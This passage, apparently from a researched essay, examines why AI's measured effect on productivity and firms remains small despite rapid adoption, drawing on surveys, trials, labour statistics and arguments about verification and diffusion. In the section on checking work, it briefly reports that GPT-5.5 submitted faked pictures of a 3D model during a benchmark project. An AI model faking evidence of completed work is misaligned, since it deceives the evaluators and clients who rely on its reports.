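Firm size explains much of the gap between 25% and 69%. Most firms are small, large firms are more likely to use AI, and the Census figure counts every firm once. For example, an economy might have nine firms with 5 workers each and one with 500. If each small firm has a 20% chance of using AI and the large one has a 70% chance, then on average 25% of firms use AI, but 66% of workers are at firms that use it. A survey of mostly larger companies will produce a much higher figure for the same economy.

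These figures also treat very different kinds of use alike. The Census figure counts a shop whose owner asked a chatbot to write one email the same as a bank that has rebuilt its call centre with AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a national sample of workers which tasks they use AI for. They found some use in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it, a pattern they call "widespread but shallow". So people doing nearly the same job differ a lot in whether they use AI, which is hard to explain if the only obstacle is what AI can do.

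The McKinsey figure has stayed flat while use of AI has grown, but profit is a poor measure of whether a technology works. If every insurer handles claims more cheaply, competition pushes down the price of insurance and the insurers may earn no more than before. Customers would then get some of the benefit, and managers would truthfully report no effect on profit.

### Gains on tasks and gains for firms

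Controlled studies usually measure one task, and many find large gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published one of the best known in 2025, on about 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that gave some of them an AI assistant before others. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, reports that productivity rose by about 14% on average, with much larger gains for new agents and little gain for the most experienced.

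METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, found that experienced software developers took about 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. It studied 16 developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

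That trial used AI tools from early 2025. A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly gave skilled people one of two models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5, and eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it doesn't measure AI's total benefit, and a script's running time is unusually easy to measure.

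Studies of whole workplaces find much smaller effects. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were expected to affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

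In the four-country survey, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026, more than 80% of firms said AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. American executives are a little more positive. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that executives report gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services, and that these come more from new products and extra demand than from cutting costs. But the measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived.

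Executives may be overestimating AI's effect on productivity, as the developers in METR's study did. Gallup found that 65% of employees at organisations with AI think it has improved their productivity. This is hard to reconcile with the Danish records unless the improvement is small or people don't spend the saved time on more work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* makes the latter point about estimates that count every saved hour as an extra hour of work.

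A gain on one task can also fail to increase the firm's output. Soto and colleagues give this as one reason why successful experiments haven't produced a visible effect on the economy. If a programmer spends 30% of her time writing code and AI doubles her speed at that, she saves 15% of her week and could do at most about 18% more work. If her code then waits in a queue for review, her team delivers nothing extra until reviews also speed up.

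### The productivity statistics

Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, published a paper in November 2026 based mostly on analysis they did in June. They found that AI adoption was growing rapidly, though most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Effects on jobs were small and mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and to a few narrow occupations. The effect on national productivity also looked small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think most of the pickup began before generative AI spread. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

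Newer figures look more impressive. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6%. Firms produced more without increasing hours worked. Mutikani (2026) wrote in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that this might explain why employers were adding only about 63,000 jobs a month while the economy grew quickly.

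Quarterly productivity growth varies too much for a single quarter to prove much. Productivity rose 2.4% over the year through the third quarter. Since it grew at a 2.1% rate in the second quarter and 4.9% in the third, growth in the two quarters before them must have averaged only about 1.3%. The longer comparison is even less impressive.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
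| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019 to 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

American productivity growth has recovered from a poor decade and is near its long-run average. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year, so the gains came from elsewhere. That is consistent with AI contributing, since it mostly helps with office work. But Soto and colleagues found that the industries most exposed to AI also had faster productivity growth than others in earlier years, and the gap hadn't clearly widened.

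In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas, an economist who tracks this research, first wrote that gains on individual tasks weren't yet visible in national figures. He changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to those figures, and now thinks they show signs of an effect from AI.

How large an effect should we expect to see? Korinek and colleagues estimated that in mid-2026 people did about 1.4% of the economy's tasks with AI. If AI makes people 35% more productive on those tasks, as in the most modest of their scenarios, the total gain is:

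1.4% × 35% ≈ 0.5%

Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's launch, this adds less than 0.15 percentage points a year. That is too small to detect in quarterly figures, which swing by several points, or even in yearly ones. So the statistics are consistent with AI working well wherever people use it, but they rule out AI having already transformed a large part of the economy.

### Reorganisation takes time

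In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed of adoption limits AI's economic effect. They separate new AI methods from the products that companies build on them, and both from the spread of those products through organisations. AI methods can improve very quickly, but the spread of products depends on how fast people learn new habits, companies change their procedures, and regulators and courts adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity.

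"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but it missed most cases when independent researchers tested it in a hospital. Hospitals would have been right to adopt such a tool slowly.

Many firms have bought AI tools without redesigning the work, much as some factories put an electric motor in the basement and kept the old shafts. Workers in the same occupation differ widely in whether they use AI, even though they could all open the same chatbot. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 47% of employees said in the second quarter that their organisation had integrated AI, but only 15% used it every day. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026)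 found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how much they collaborate.

Soto and colleagues add that a company has to pay a fixed cost to connect an AI system to the company's records and software before the system can take over a whole process. Nobody can observe this cost directly, and it doesn't necessarily fall when the model gets cheaper.

The weakness of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that better AI could shorten the delay. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's database. A new firm also has no old procedures to change. How much this helps depends on whether the delay comes mainly from technical work, which AI can speed up, or from getting people to agree on who is responsible for what.

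### Checking the work

Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, thinks the main obstacle is that a person has to check AI output whenever somebody is accountable for the result, as a lawyer, doctor or engineer is. He calls the time this takes the "verification tax". The real gain is the time AI saves in producing a draft minus the time a person spends making sure it is right.

The time it takes to check AI's work limits productivity, like any weak link. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work yourself, even instant, free drafts make you at most five times as productive. If it takes half as long, the limit is two. If you have to reconstruct the whole argument to be sure of it, AI saves no time. Customer support answers are easy to check, and support agents became more productive with AI. The developers in METR's study spent much of their extra time reviewing and correcting what the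 AI had written.

In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court that contained citations an AI had made up. The firm's reviewers missed them, but opposing lawyers found them.

Frey uses the argument to predict that AI will fall short of the computer boom of 1995 to 2004. Computers predictably sped up calculation and access to information. A spreadsheet with the wrong inputs gives the wrong answer, but its arithmetic is still correct. An article found online was as reliable as the paper copy in a library. AI produces writing and code itself and can make errors that look right, so its users still need the expertise it was meant to replace. Firms that hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts will later have fewer people able to check its work. Frey wants audit trails, clear standards of care, and rules like one from a federal judge in Texas, who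 requires lawyers to certify that they have verified anything an AI drafted.

The Remote Labor Index offers good evidence for him. The testers tried replacing their human judges with AI, which would have been much cheaper. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but rated GPT-5.5's success almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times too high. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself. So AI can't yet check this kind of work, although it can do more and more of it.

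His argument is weakest where a computer can do the checking. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can verify, so no one has to read it line by line to trust it. A lot of software comes with tests that do part of the same job. Companies already pay senior staff to check junior staff's work, so some of the verification tax isn't new. If AI made fewer mistakes than a junior colleague, people might reasonably check it less.

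Frey's prediction about the computer boom is still hard to judge. When he wrote in May, he could point to productivity growth of only 0.2% in a year, on a measure that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The 2.4% growth in the year to the third quarter is much closer to the boom's pace of 2.8%, but the boom lasted about nine years, and nobody has shown that AI caused the recent growth.

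### What people want to buy

In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle doubts that making things more cheaply is enough to produce growth. She argues that growth comes from solving problems that people care about and haven't yet solved. Once a technology has solved a problem, what it supplies becomes cheap and its share of the economy shrinks.

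Her examples are printing and electric light. Scribes in fifteenth-century Europe made perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year. Fifty years after Gutenberg's press, printers were making millions of books. In the mid-nineteenth century a person had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light, and by the late twentieth century less than half a second of work was enough. Printing now makes up about 0.5% of the British economy, and electricity generation about 2%. She expects AI's share of the economy to fall in the same way, while people spend more on trust, relationships and things made by hand.

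Moll and Imas make a similar point about spending, which is plausible as an account of the distant future. But electricity's small share of spending doesn't show that it added little to growth. People spend little on electricity because it became so cheap, and that fall in price was the benefit. Factories that spent 3% of their costs on power still raised their output by far more than 3% when they switched to electric motors.

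Weak demand also doesn't explain much of the limit on AI's economic effect in 2026. Clients already pay for the kinds of projects in the Remote Labor Index and would presumably like to pay less. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November, found that freelance projects related to AI have larger budgets and more hours than others. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and AI projects may attract clients with more money. Still, the finding is no sign that buyers are running out of work they want done.

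### Hidden investment, or agents that are too new

Official statistics may be missing some of the effect. Firms are probably reorganising around AI more than they were two years ago, which would put them in the early dip of the productivity J-curve, when statistics miss some of what they invest in the change. Either this hidden investment or wishful thinking could explain why executives perceive gains that researchers can't find, and no one has measured the investment well enough to distinguish the two explanations.

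A simpler explanation is that the capable agents have only just arrived. Every workplace study described above measured the effect of much weaker AI:

- The Danish workers answered their surveys in 2023 and 2024.
- The four-country survey finished in January 2026, when the best agents could complete only a few per cent of the freelance projects.
- The Federal Reserve economists did most of their work in June, a month before the index recorded its first score above 10%.
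- The latest productivity figures end in September, and Fable 5.2 came out in November.

A company can't have reorganised around an agent that has existed for a month. This explanation fits the timing better than the others, and it doesn't assume that companies are slow or foolish. It predicts that if the agents are as useful as the index suggests, firms that adopt them heavily should pull ahead of similar firms in the next two or three years. If that doesn't happen, both Frey and Narayanan and Kapoor will look right about the remaining obstacles.

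AI's newness can't fully explain its limited economic effect, because ordinary chatbots have been useful for simple writing and research since 2023, and many people whose jobs involve a lot of both still don't use them.

### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

Measured by the share of people who use it, AI is spreading unusually fast. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached about 20% after three years. Gallup found that 21% of employees used AI at work at least occasionally in 2023, and that share has since more than doubled (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

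| Share of US employees who use AI at work | Spring 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 40% | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 19% | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Every day | 8% | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparing the adoption rates of AI and personal computers ignores how much people use each technology and what it costs to start. A personal computer was a major purchase in the 1980s, and people who bought one usually meant to use it a lot, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. They suggest that, measured by hours of use, AI might be spreading more slowly than computers did.

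Measured by how much it is used, AI seems to be ahead of where electric motors were at the same age. Six years after the first American factory motors, electricity supplied less than 1% of the power that drove factory machines, and after sixteen years it supplied 5%. About three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, people did about 1.4% of the economy's tasks with AI. The comparison is rough because the first measure covers only factory power, while the second covers all work, a much larger area for a technology to spread through.

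Gallup's figures show daily use of AI rising by about one and a half percentage points each quarter, with no sign of speeding up so far. At that pace, half of American employees would use AI every day by about 2032. That would be very fast compared with the spread of electricity, but slow compared with the agents' progress on the freelance projects, from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months.
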